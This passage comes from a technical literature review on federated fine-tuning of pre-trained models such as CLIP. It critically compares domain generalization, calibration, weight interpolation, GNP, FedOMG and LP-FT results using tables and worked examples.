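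To separate class information from domain information, clients also train two small networks that map CLIP's features to fixed target vectors. One network has a target for each class and the other has one for each domain. The targets are spread as far apart as possible, so with $K$ classes, every pair of class targets has a cosine similarity of $-1/(K-1)$. Because all clients use the same fixed targets, a client with few examples of a class can't shift that class's target. Training then moves the text vectors towards the correct class and domain targets.

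Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Domain Generalization with Domain-specific Soft Prompts Generation*, left out one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. Each training domain belonged to a separate client, so there were three clients for PACS and Office-Home and five for DomainNet. Their method, FedDSPG, learns to generate prompts because it needs one for a domain that no client has trained on.

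Each client first learns a prompt for its own domain. It then trains a generator that takes an image's features and random noise and outputs a prompt. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated prompts from learned ones. The server averages the clients' generators. The generator then makes a prompt for each image from a new domain. On Office-Home, removing the generator lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 82.5%, so it contributed most of the method's 3-point lead over PromptFL.

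The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method and dataset | Domain absent from training? | Untuned CLIP | PromptFL | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDEAP, PACS | No | 93.15 | 96.94 | 99.06 |
| FedDEAP, DomainNet (126 classes) | No | 80.71 | 84.74 | 86.27 |
| FedDEAP, Office-Caltech10 | No | 93.73 | 96.48 | 97.88 |
| FedDEAP, DDR (retinal photographs) | No | Not reported | 74.32 | 75.45 |
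| FedDSPG, PACS | Yes | Not reported | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| FedDSPG, Office-Home | Yes | Not reported | 82.3 | 85.3 |
| FedDSPG, DomainNet (345 classes) | Yes | Not reported | 71.3 | 75.6 |

FedDEAP beats untuned CLIP on all three datasets that allow the comparison, but it was tested on domains that clients had trained on. Most of its gain on PACS comes from sketches, where untuned CLIP scored 80.3% and FedDEAP scored 98.9%. A new domain would have no local prompt, and using another client's prompt would probably reduce accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues applied each client's prompt to images from the other domains, accuracy was highest where the prompt and domain matched.

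Ma and colleagues' domain tests have the same limitation, because every domain had clients. Even so, PromptFL did not always improve on untuned CLIP. With 18 clients, all the images and α = 0.1 within each domain, PromptFL averaged 87.0% on a ten-class version of DomainNet, compared with 87.7% for untuned CLIP and 93.5% for FedDTL.

Wu and colleagues test FedDSPG in the right setting but omit untuned CLIP, so their results can't show whether federated training made the model more or less robust. A further experiment, in which they trained on DomainNet and tested on PACS, can be roughly compared with results from Zheng and colleagues. FedDSPG scored 93.0% and FedTPG, the best of the earlier methods, scored 90.7%. Zheng and colleagues found that untuned CLIP scored 93.15% on PACS, using an encoder that divides images into coarser patches and is usually weaker. The test images and descriptions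 may have differed, but the comparison gives little reason to think that either method improved on untuned CLIP when trained on another dataset.

The DomainNet scores also contain an unexplained gap. On quick drawings, which are rough sketches made in a few seconds, the two oldest prompt methods scored 12.1% and 16.4%, while the federated methods scored between 41.6% and 63.0%. The best of these scores are close to those in the FedGaLore paper, which doesn't describe holding out any style. Wu and colleagues took some baseline results from earlier papers and reproduced others, so different set-ups may explain the baseline scores, but not FedDSPG's own 63.0%.

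### Does the model know when it is wrong?

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{|b_g|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b_g) - \text{conf}(b_g)\bigr|.$$

Here $|b_g|$ is the number of predictions in bin $g$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model classifies 100 images. It is 95% confident about 60 of them and gets 54 right, which is 90%. It is 70% confident about the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. Its ECE is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7%.

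Singha, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2025), in *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?*, measured calibration in three settings. In the first, they divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among 100 clients at α = 0.5, with ten clients participating in each round. In the second, they used three datasets with four domains each and assigned every domain to two clients, again at α = 0.5. In the third, they tested unseen classes on five datasets, using ten clients with no classes in common and 16 images per class. The paper doesn't describe keeping any domain out of training in the second setting, so only the third clearly tests classes or domains not seen in training.

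They compared prompt tuning with methods that train small parts of the encoders, including LoRA and its variants DoRA and VeRA. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, both in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Several domains | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFL | 72.43 / 9.27 | 91.25 / 2.87 | 82.98 / 4.11 |
| FedOTP (prompts) | 74.81 / 14.44 | 91.07 / 9.34 | 29.52 / 21.88 |
| VeRA | 72.84 / 10.57 | 91.03 / 3.29 | 82.20 / 5.61 |
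| LoRA | 83.70 / 6.70 | 93.11 / 2.37 | 86.25 / 3.91 |
| DoRA | 83.18 / 6.88 | 93.11 / 1.88 | 86.40 / 3.70 |

Singha and colleagues recommend training the encoders with LoRA, DoRA or a similar adapter method instead of tuning prompts. On unseen classes, this improves accuracy more than calibration. LoRA was 3.3 points more accurate than PromptFL, but its calibration error was only 0.2 points lower. Penalising miscalibration during training slightly raised LoRA's calibration error on these classes.

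The same study also compares federated and pooled training, but only on in-distribution data. With prompt tuning on CIFAR-100, expected calibration error was 9.27% when training was federated and 1.93% when the same method used pooled data. Some of this difference may come from how the scores were computed. The federated figures are averages over the clients' own test sets, which would have about 100 images each if the clients divide CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images.

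ECE is too high on small samples. If a perfectly calibrated model is 80% confident about each of 100 images, its measured accuracy will typically differ from 80% by about 3 points by chance. Sorting the images into ten bins makes the average gap larger, because each bin has fewer images. With 10,000 images in a single bin, the gap would be about 0.3 points.

Label skew adds to the difference. Suppose a model is 80% confident everywhere, but is right 90% of the time on one client's classes and 70% of the time on another's. Each client would see a calibration error of 10 percentage points, while a test on their combined data would show none. The miscalibration is real for each client, but federated training may not have caused it. Scoring the pooled model and untuned CLIP on the same client test sets would show how much of the increase remains.

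Singha and colleagues leave untuned CLIP out of their main tables, so the tables don't show whether federated tuning harmed its calibration on unseen classes. On CIFAR-100, however, they report that two federated prompt methods, FedPGP and FedPHA, were better calibrated than untuned CLIP. Their claim that prompt tuning harms calibration is therefore better supported in comparison with pooled tuning than with no tuning.

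In their theoretical explanation, changing the prompts moves the class descriptions directly, so a small gap between federated and pooled weights can change the model's confidence a lot, as in the cat and dog example. The experiment meant to confirm this cannot be relied on yet, because its description says the plotted curves illustrate the expected result and must be replaced by measurements, but then treats them as measured. VeRA's CIFAR-100 score also differs between tables, 72.84% in one and 80.95% in another, for what appears to be the same experiment.

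The choice of encoder seems to matter more than the choice between prompts and LoRA, at least on familiar data. This simpler explanation fits several of the results on CIFAR-10. PromptFL, which uses text prompts, reached 92.4% accuracy with an ECE of 4.9%. LoRA did no better when clients trained it only in the text encoder (92.6% and 5.0%), but much better when they trained it only in the image encoder (97.1% and 2.9%). Prompts inserted in the image encoder also beat text prompts, with 95.3% accuracy and an ECE of 3.5%.

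## Can the server restore robustness by correcting the averaged weights?

A server can change the averaged weights without seeing any client's data, and such changes have raised accuracy on shifted data in several experiments. It is much less certain that they repair the damage caused by differences between clients. The best-supported method, weight interpolation, comes from fine-tuning on pooled data, and researchers have barely tried it in federated training. Du and colleagues' proposed remedy, GNP, gave its largest gain where ordinary training had failed altogether.

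### Mixing pre-trained and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced a form of weight interpolation called WiSE-FT. They fine-tune a model as usual and then mix the result with the pre-trained weights:

$$\theta_w = (1-w)\,\theta_0 + w\,\theta_1.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the pre-trained weights, $\theta_1$ is the fine-tuned weights, and the mixing weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.70, $w = 0.5$ puts it at 0.60. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either original.

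The main test fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and measured percentage accuracy on ImageNet and five shifted versions of it. One of these, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs that an older network misclassified.

| Test set | Pre-trained ($w = 0$) | Fine-tuned ($w = 1$) | Halfway ($w = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
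| Sketches | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Average of five shifts | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

The halfway model beat both originals on all six test sets. Picking the best $w$ for the shifted sets would have added only another 0.5 points, so Wortsman and colleagues recommend $w = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the new data. On six further shifts, including satellite and wildlife images, the halfway model scored 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than the fine-tuned one and lost at most 0.3 points on in-distribution (ID) data.

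The reason this works is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the head, because mixing the weights then mixes the class scores. Suppose that for a photograph of a lemon, the fine-tuned model scores "lemon" 4 points above "orange", while the pre-trained model scores it 1 point below. The model halfway between them scores "lemon" 1.5 points higher. For a sketch of a lemon, the fine-tuned model might score "lemon" 1 point below "orange" and the pre-trained model 3 points above, so the halfway model scores it 1 point higher. The halfway model therefore classifies both images correctly, although each original model gets one wrong. In the experiments, the fine-tuned model tended to have the larger lead on ImageNet, and the pre-trained model on most of the shifted sets.

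This argument doesn't apply when fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, because mixing weights is then not the same as mixing scores. Starting from the same weights helps, as it did when McMahan and colleagues averaged two networks. A fine-tuned network starts from the pre-trained weights and often stays in a region where every point on the line between the two sets of weights has low error. Why some models on that line also do better on shifted data is still an open problem.

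Interpolation is practical for federations because the server can change $w$ after training, whereas repeating a training run takes a lot of resources. Wortsman and colleagues found two learning rates whose ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points but whose accuracy on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points. Clients checking accuracy on their own data could not tell which rate was better on shifted data.

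### Changing early layers less

Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, scale the changes in different layers by different amounts. They multiply the change in layer $\ell$ of $L$ by

$$s + (1-s)\,\frac{\ell-1}{L-1}.$$

With 12 layers and $s = 0.5$, the first layer keeps half of its change, the sixth keeps 73% and the last keeps all of it. The idea is that early layers hold general features and later ones hold task-specific features.

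Fine-tuning CLIP separately on eight image tasks raised average accuracy on the task used for fine-tuning from 48.3% to 90.5%, but lowered accuracy on the other seven from 48.3% to 38.0%. LiNeS restored accuracy on the other tasks to 48.0% and reduced accuracy on the fine-tuning task by only 0.2 points. The other tasks have different classes, so this result concerns forgetting more than out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy as defined here. Choosing $s$ also required data from both the fine-tuning task and the other tasks. A better test of robustness applied LiNeS, with $s$ fixed at 0.5, to 70 models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Average accuracy rose on ImageNet and on its shifted versions, and combining LiNeS with interpolation gave better trade-offs between the two than interpolation alone.

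LiNeS may not suit damage caused by differences between clients. Luo and colleagues found that clients' models disagree most in the last layers, which LiNeS changes least. But the results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that small changes in early layers accumulate after averaging, and LiNeS would reduce those changes.

In the experiment closest to a federated test, Wang and colleagues merged eight models, each fine-tuned on a different task, much like one round with eight very different clients. LiNeS raised the merged model's average accuracy on those tasks from 69.7% to 74.2%. In their text experiments, they applied LiNeS only to the decoder, the part of a language model that generates text, and RoBERTa has no decoder.

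### Interpolation after federated training

The server already has the pre-trained weights and the final average, so it needs nothing else to interpolate between them. With LoRA, it can multiply each correction $BA$ by $w$.

It matters which old weights the server mixes in. Suppose a weight's pre-trained value is 1 and the clients' average comes back as 5 every round, whatever the server sends out. If the server averages that 5 with the previous round's value, the weight moves to 3, 4, 4.5 and so on toward 5, so mixing only slows the change. If the server averages the 5 with the pre-trained value instead, the weight stays at 3.

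*On the Effectiveness of Adaptation Strategies for VLM-Based Federated Learning* (Lösche, Büyüktaş and colleagues, 2026) tests interpolation after federated training. Eight clients, each with satellite images of one European country from the BigEarthNet dataset, fine-tuned CLIP to recognise types of land cover. The table shows the models' scores before interpolation, in per cent. The BigEarthNet score is mean average precision, which is higher when the correct labels rank above the wrong ones, and the other columns give accuracy.

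| What the clients trained | BigEarthNet (ID) | EuroSAT (satellite) | RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.2 | 44.8 | 69.2 | 75.6 |
| Everything | 78.3 | 40.0 | 15.4 | 7.8 |
| Image encoder | 74.8 | 34.2 | 31.8 | 63.1 |
| Text encoder | 68.8 | 45.5 | 54.9 | 61.9 |
| LoRA | 79.1 | 19.9 | 40.4 | 75.1 |

They then mixed the fully fine-tuned weights with the original ones and looked for a mixture that performed better on BigEarthNet while losing at most 1% on ImageNet. When the model was trained to convergence, mixing in even a small share of the fine-tuned weights lowered ImageNet performance by more than 1%. Shorter training gave a better compromise, but too little left the model poorly adapted to satellite images.

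A likely reason is that long training of both encoders moved the model out of the region where interpolation works. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) offers a similar explanation for a pooled model that did not do best near $w = 0.5$. Federation may have had little to do with it, but the experiment did not include a pooled model trained for equally long, so we can't separate the effect of federation from that of long training.

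The experiment also measures interpolation's effect only on BigEarthNet and ImageNet, so it doesn't show whether interpolation would recover accuracy on other satellite images. ImageNet is a poor substitute for those images, because LoRA kept almost all of CLIP's ImageNet accuracy but lost more than half of its accuracy on EuroSAT. A server that used public ImageNet pictures to choose $w$ could therefore lose robustness without detecting it.

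Experiments on pooled data give some reason to expect that interpolation can work on an average of several models. *Model soups* (2022) averaged CLIP models fine-tuned with different settings, then mixed the average with the pre-trained weights, which further raised accuracy on shifted data. But those models were all trained on the same task, so averaging them did not require reconciling clients with different labels.

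*Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (2021) replaces the single $w$ with a measure of how important each weight is to each model. It reports better trade-offs than plain interpolation, but it fine-tuned models on the shifted datasets, so the models had already seen that kind of data. Clients would also have to compute the importance measures from their data and upload them.

### A new head has nothing to restore

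*Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) points out that WiSE-FT works only for models that can do the task before fine-tuning. This includes CLIP but excludes RoBERTa with a randomly initialized head.

Interpolating toward the starting weights can make the model worse on both familiar and unseen inputs, because it moves the head partway back to a bad starting value. In the earlier two-input model, the head started at 0.5. Halfway back to the starting weights, the head is 0.67 and the first feature weight is 1.10. The response to the unseen input, which should be 1, falls from 0.83 to 0.67, and the response to the familiar input falls from 1 to 0.73.

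The clients could avoid this by first training the head alone, as in LP-FT. The server would then have a working classifier on an unchanged encoder, and could interpolate between that model and the fully fine-tuned one. Du and colleagues cite WiSE-FT but do not compare GNP with any interpolation method.

### How GNP changes each round

GNP stands for General Noisy Projection. After the usual FedAvg average, the server takes four more steps:

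1. It projects the new trainable weights onto the previous round's weights, which gives the part of the new weights that points in the old direction.
2. It subtracts this projection from the new weights. The remainder, $\theta_r$, is what Du and colleagues call the robustness vector.
3. It draws Gaussian noise $\theta_n$ of the same length as $\theta_r$.
4. It removes a fraction $\gamma$ of the remainder, adds the same fraction of the noise, and sends the result to the clients:

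$$\tilde\theta = \theta_{\text{new}} - \gamma\,(\theta_r - \theta_n), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\tau \times \text{GDA} \times \text{LSVR}}{\text{SVE}}.$$

The three indicators are computed from the head's weights. GDA measures how far the weights have turned since the last round, LSVR measures the share of the weights that lies in their strongest direction, and SVE measures how evenly they are spread across directions. Du and colleagues fix $\tau$ at 20 and recompute $\gamma$ every ten rounds.

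Suppose the previous weights were (1, 0) and the new average is (1.2, 0.5). The projection of the new average onto the previous weights is (1.2, 0), so the remainder is (0, 0.5). The new average has length 1.3, so the GDA is 0.5/1.3, or about 0.38. (GNP computes the GDA from the head alone, but this example uses one vector for all the weights.) If LSVR is 0.13 and SVE is 5, then $\gamma$ is 0.2. Removing a fifth of the remainder gives (1.2, 0.4). If the noise is (0.3, −0.4), adding a fifth of it gives (1.26, 0.32).

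This formula strengthens the correction when the head becomes lopsided, so the server needs no information about the clients' labels. Using the LSVR values from the LoRA runs, and assuming that all the other singular values of the head's hidden layer are equal, $\gamma$ would rise from about 0.19 times the GDA at α = 10 to about 2.5 times the GDA at α = 0.1. The formula doesn't cap $\gamma$ at 1, and above 1 the correction would reverse the remainder instead of shrinking it.

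The printed algorithm also starts with $\gamma = 1$ and first recomputes it in round ten. If the server followed this literally, it would replace the whole remainder with noise for the first nine rounds and discard nearly everything new the clients had learned, though the code may work differently.

### Where GNP helped

Du and colleagues tested GNP with the four parameter-efficient methods. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding GNP to each.

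| Method | α | Amazon (ID) | DynaSent | SemEval | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 10 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| | 1 | +0.3 | +1.1 | +3.2 | +4.2 |
| | 0.1 | −1.0 | +1.2 | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| Prefix tuning | 10 | +0.4 | +1.8 | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| | 1 | −0.2 | −0.6 | +1.2 | +1.9 |
| | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adapters | 10 | +0.9 | +1.3 | +1.3 | +2.0 |
| | 1 | −0.8 | +2.6 | +7.7 | +7.1 |
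| | 0.1 | +5.0 | +7.6 | +12.3 | +26.5 |
| LoRA | 10 | 0.0 | +1.1 | +3.9 | −0.4 |
| | 1 | −0.1 | +4.7 | +7.2 | +8.5 |
| | 0.1 | +0.7 | +10.1 | +4.6 | +11.6 |

The largest gain, from 37.4% to 63.9% on SST with adapters at α = 0.1, is poor evidence that GNP restores robustness. Without GNP, that model scored the same as one that labels every text "positive", so GNP seems to have fixed a failed training run, which a lower learning rate might also have done. Prefix tuning failed in the same way, but GNP changed none of its four scores. Du and colleagues suggest that prefix tuning's SVE had fallen too low for added noise to help.

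The results at α = 1 are more persuasive because none of those models had collapsed. With GNP, LoRA's accuracy on SST rose from 59.4% to 67.9%. Between α = 10 and α = 1, LoRA's average accuracy on the three shifted sets fell by 9.7 points without GNP and 4.4 points with it. For adapters, GNP reduced the drop from 7.0 points to 2.7. BitFit and prefix tuning gained less.

At α = 10, GNP lowered SST accuracy for three of the four methods by at most 1 point, which is within the sampling error for such a small test set. Each score is again a single reported result. Du and colleagues report no results for GNP with full fine-tuning.

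### What does the projection preserve?

Du and colleagues describe GNP as passing robustness from the pre-trained model to the fine-tuned one, but the algorithm uses the previous round's weights instead of the pre-trained ones. Using the pre-trained weights would be hard for most of these methods, because adapters, prefix modules and the new head don't exist in the pre-trained model.

A model held close to its previous weights in each round can still drift far from its pre-trained weights. If the weights turned by one degree in the same direction every round, they would be at right angles to their starting point after 90 rounds. Each round's remainder would be less than 2% of the weights' length, so GNP would make only small corrections.

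The idea for the remainder comes from *Robust Weight Signatures*, where Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023) used it quite differently. Starting from the same weights, they fine-tuned one image model on clean pictures and another on pictures with a defect such as blur. They then subtracted from the second model's weight change the part that pointed in the same direction as the first model's change. The remainder should describe how to cope with blur, and adding it to a clean model did make that model more robust to blur.

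Cai and colleagues therefore had a reason to link their remainder with robustness, since only one of their two models had trained on blurred pictures. GNP's remainder doesn't come from a comparison like this. It contains whatever changed the direction of the weights since the last round, useful or not. GNP also subtracts part of its remainder, whereas Cai and colleagues add theirs.

The result also depends on how the server projects a matrix. Cai and colleagues project onto the space spanned by a matrix's columns. The columns of a full-rank 768 × 768 matrix span the whole space, so the same operation in GNP would leave no remainder and change nothing. Du and colleagues' formula divides by $A^\top A$, which is a single number only if $A$ is a vector, so the calculation above treats the weights as a vector.

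GNP may help simply by smoothing training. Removing part of each round's turn would reduce the swings that uneven labels cause between rounds, and leave the final model less biased towards the labels of the last few rounds. The results at α = 1 fit this explanation fairly well. Accuracy mostly rose on the shifted sets, but fell slightly for three of the four methods on Amazon, where a bias towards "positive" can help.

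If smoothing is the cause, the server could get the same benefit by taking shorter steps or averaging the weights from several rounds. Wortsman and colleagues found that a running average of the weights during pooled training could match the best trade-offs from interpolation, so averaging across rounds would be a strong baseline that adds little computation.

The noise may contribute nothing. Du and colleagues do not test the noise and the projection separately. They report that GNP often improves the three indicators, but this does not show that the noise helps, because random noise spreads a matrix's strength over more directions whether or not the new directions are useful. For example, noise that raised singular values of 8, 1 and 1 to 9, 2 and 2 would raise SVE from 0.64 to 0.83 and lower LSVR from 0.80 to 0.69 without the model learning anything.

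### Favouring the client that the average helps least

A server can also change how it combines the updates, instead of correcting the average afterwards. *Federated Domain Generalization with Data-free On-server Matching Gradient* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes FedOMG, a method for clients whose data come from different domains. It looks for an update that is aligned with every client's, on the theory that a feature useful in all the training domains is more likely to work in a new one.

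Suppose client A returns the update (2, 0) and client B returns (0, 1). Their plain average is (1, 0.5). For a small step, each client's benefit is proportional to the dot product of its own update and the server's, which is 2 for A and 0.5 for B. FedOMG adds a vector half as long as the average, in the direction that most helps the client that benefits least. Here that client is B, so the direction is (0, 1) and the new update is (1, 1.06). This raises B's dot product to 1.06 and leaves A's at 2.

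Nguyen and colleagues trained on all but one of a dataset's domains, tested on the missing one, and repeated this for each domain. The table gives average percentage accuracy on the missing domains. The FedAvg figure for PACS is the mean of its four domain scores, because the printed average of 82.7% doesn't match them.

| Dataset | FedAvg | FedOMG | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 73.1 | 82.0 | 8.9 |
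| PACS | 82.2 | 88.4 | 6.2 |
| Office-Home | 63.5 | 70.0 | 6.5 |

FedOMG's results are better evidence about new domains than the GNP experiment, because FedOMG gained accuracy on all 12 missing domains and the scores come with measures of spread. There is also some support for the mechanism. When PACS photographs were the missing domain, FedAvg's update agreed much more closely with the sketch client than with the others, while FedOMG's agreed more evenly with all the clients.

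Some of the gain could still come from longer steps. In the example, FedOMG's update is 30% longer than the average, so FedAvg with a longer server step would be a useful comparison. The tests on missing domains also don't vary how much the clients' labels differ, which is the kind of difference Du and colleagues studied.

FedOMG needs each client's update separately, whereas interpolation, LiNeS and GNP need only the average. FedOMG therefore cannot be used with secure aggregation, which encrypts the updates and reveals only their sum to the server.

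Reweighting the clients also can't supply knowledge that none of them has. Nguyen and colleagues prove an error bound for a new domain that includes the distance between that domain and the training domains, which the server can't reduce. On PACS, Zheng and colleagues got 93.15% accuracy from CLIP without fine-tuning, almost 5 points more than FedOMG, so a better pre-trained model may help more than a better way of combining updates.

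## Can clients train locally without distorting shared features?

Clients can, to some extent, train locally without distorting shared features. When clients' inputs differ, a client that trains the head first or stays close to the shared weights can adapt the model to its own data and keep much more of the model's accuracy on other clients' data. Neither precaution helps much when clients have very different labels, as they do in Du and colleagues' experiments. Methods that change the federated training look more promising for uneven labels, but their tests use data like the clients' own.

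### Adapting a finished model

In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Chen and colleagues trained shared models with FedAvg for 100 rounds. Each client then fine-tuned a copy for 15 passes over its own data, with no further averaging. The main comparison was between full fine-tuning, LP-FT and proximal tuning, which trains the whole model but adds a penalty for moving away from the shared weights $\theta_G$. Client $k$ then minimizes

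$$F_k(\theta) + \mu\,\|\theta - \theta_G\|^2,$$

where $F_k$ is its ordinary loss and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Each cell gives percentage accuracy on the other clients' test data, then on the client's own.

| Dataset | How clients differ | Full fine-tuning | Proximal tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | Image style | 42.48 / 64.90 | 56.05 / 67.20 | 57.52 / 68.50 |
| Digit5 | Source of the digits | 67.87 / 91.17 | 81.40 / 92.09 | 82.78 / 91.20 |
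| CIFAR-10-C | Type of image corruption | 44.16 / 54.50 | 53.58 / 61.76 | 55.35 / 63.55 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Type of image corruption | 14.45 / 20.05 | 19.96 / 27.38 | 25.44 / 32.60 |
| CelebA (faces) | Link between sex and hair colour | 73.76 / 90.55 | 81.11 / 93.74 | 83.32 / 93.24 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Link between sex and diagnosis | 76.25 / 76.18 | 76.63 / 76.44 | 77.54 / 77.64 |

LP-FT kept the most accuracy on other clients' data in all six cases. But the penalty on how far the weights move, used alone, achieved about 90% of LP-FT's gain over full fine-tuning on DomainNet and Digit5, and half of it on CIFAR-100-C. Most of the benefit on the first two datasets therefore doesn't depend on training the head first.

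Digit5 gives the clearest comparison, because the three methods are within one point of one another on the client's own data but up to 15 points apart on other clients' data. On CIFAR-100-C, full fine-tuning was also 12.6 points worse than LP-FT on the client's own test images, so LP-FT is probably preventing some ordinary overfitting there, which would hurt accuracy everywhere.

Full fine-tuning and proximal tuning kept losing accuracy on other clients' data as local training went on, even with lower learning rates or stronger penalties. The results don't include the shared model's accuracy before the clients tuned it, so they don't show how much accuracy LP-FT still loses.

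Chen and colleagues also tried LoRA and adapters in a vision transformer on DomainNet. The best accuracy on other clients' data was 26.75% with LoRA and 39.83% with adapters, against 57.52% for LP-FT. However, the LP-FT scores are identical to the earlier ResNet-50 results, so they probably come from that model rather than the vision transformer. This makes the comparison with LP-FT harder to trust than the 13-point gap between adapters and LoRA.

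### Did the features cause the loss?

Chen and colleagues measure feature distortion as the average distance that fine-tuning moves the features of a client's examples. For client $k$ with $n$ examples $x_j$, this is

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl\|f(\theta_G; x_j) - f(\theta_k; x_j)\bigr\|,$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $\theta_k$ is the client's tuned model. On DomainNet, tuning methods that moved the features further also lost more accuracy on other clients' data. Full fine-tuning moved them a lot and LP-FT much less.

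The formula uses only the client's own examples, so it doesn't measure how the features of anyone else's data changed. Distance is also a crude measure of damage. If an encoder doubled all its features and the head halved its weights to match, $\Delta_k$ would be large, but every prediction would stay the same.

LP-FT might also preserve accuracy by fitting the local data less closely. To test this, Chen and colleagues used loss flooding on Digit5, which keeps each client's training loss near a chosen level by reversing the gradient step whenever the loss falls below it. They compared the methods at levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and LP-FT did better on other clients' data each time.

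This is good evidence against the simpler explanation, but it doesn't show that the encoder is responsible. Two models with the same training loss can differ in their heads as well as their features. Training a new head for each encoder on all the clients' data would separate these two effects, as it did for Luo and colleagues.

### What the theory establishes

The theoretical argument uses a linear model in which all clients draw on the same set of features but weight them differently. Client $i$'s true rule is $y = v_i^\top B_\star x$. Its head $v_i$ has a part $v_{\text{com}}$ that all clients share, plus a weight $\lambda$ on one feature that only client $i$ uses. A larger $\lambda$ makes the clients' rules differ more. The shared model starts with the correct features $B_\star$ and the head $v_{\text{com}}$, which puts no weight on the client-specific features.

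A lemma describes one step of full fine-tuning on client $i$. If $b_j$ is a shared feature, $v_j$ is its weight in the head and $\eta$ is the step size, the feature becomes

$$b_j + \eta\lambda v_j\, b_{(i)},$$

where $b_{(i)}$ is the client's own feature. Each shared feature absorbs a little of the client's own feature, and absorbs more when the clients' rules differ more.

Suppose client 1's rule is $x_1 + x_2$, client 2's is $x_1 + x_3$, and the shared model computes $x_1$. After one step of size 0.1 on client 1, the shared feature becomes $x_1 + 0.1x_2$. The head also gives $x_2$ a weight of 0.1, so the model computes $x_1 + 0.2x_2$. LP-FT leaves the features alone but trains the head until the model computes $x_1 + x_2$. With independent inputs of variance 1, the mean squared errors are:

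| Model | Output | Error on client 1 | Error on client 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One step of full fine-tuning | $x_1 + 0.2x_2$ | 0.64 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| LP-FT | $x_1 + x_2$ | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues state a theorem that when clients' inputs have the same distribution, LP-FT's average loss over all clients is never higher than that of one step of full fine-tuning. The example contradicts this. Their proof omits part of LP-FT's error on other clients (here, the missing $x_3$) but includes the same error for full fine-tuning. With that term restored, LP-FT does better only when the single step is so large that full fine-tuning overshoots client 1's own rule.

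It is also unfair to compare a single step of full fine-tuning with a fully trained head. If full fine-tuning continued until the model fitted client 1's data, the model would also compute $x_1 + x_2$, because the inputs vary in every direction and no other linear function fits. The distortion that Kumar and colleagues described requires directions in which the training data do not vary, so it cannot occur here.

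In another theorem, the inputs differ too, with each client's inputs scattered around its own centre. The claim is that LP-FT has the lower average loss when $\lambda$ is below some threshold. The proof relies on LP-FT's loss approaching zero as $\lambda$ does, while full fine-tuning's does not. But when $\lambda$ is zero, the shared model already computes every client's rule exactly, so the gradient is zero and full fine-tuning changes nothing. Both losses therefore approach zero, and the proof doesn't establish the threshold.

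The lemma still describes a real way for local training to alter shared features, and the measured accuracies don't depend on the theorems. Chen and colleagues also made the Digit5 clients' labelling rules conflict by swapping some of each client's labels. With 20% to 50% of labels swapped, LP-FT led full fine-tuning by 14 to 18 points on other clients' data. The lead was 15 points without swapping, so most of it seems to come from differences between clients' images.

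### Why uneven labels are harder

When Chen and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients by label at α = 0.1, the benefit almost disappeared. Full fine-tuning scored 16.67% on other clients' data, proximal tuning 17.42% and LP-FT 17.73%. All three scored between 87% and 90% on the client's own data.

This is likely because LP-FT starts by training the head on the client's own labels. If a client has mostly images of cats and dogs, the head can reduce the loss by never predicting "ship", and it can learn this before the encoder changes. The final model would then misclassify ships even if its features still separated them perfectly. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the features were damaged, but it shows that protecting them isn't enough to protect accuracy.

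This limits how much LP-FT can reduce the loss of robustness that Du and colleagues reported. But their clients had one advantage over those in this experiment, because the server combined their models after every round, which restored some of what each had forgotten.

### From a client's copy to a shared model

Accuracy on other clients' data measures how much a model forgets during local tuning, not how well it works on an unseen source. The shared model may never have worked well at a hospital outside the federation, so it may have less to forget there. Local tuning could even help if that hospital resembles the client that did the tuning. LP-FT improved accuracy on new sources in pooled training and may do so here too, but these experiments did not test this because every source was in the federation.

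A shared model trained over many rounds is a different case, because clients have less time to drift between averages. Repeating LP-FT in every round could backfire under label skew, because each client would refit the head to its own labels before updating the encoder.

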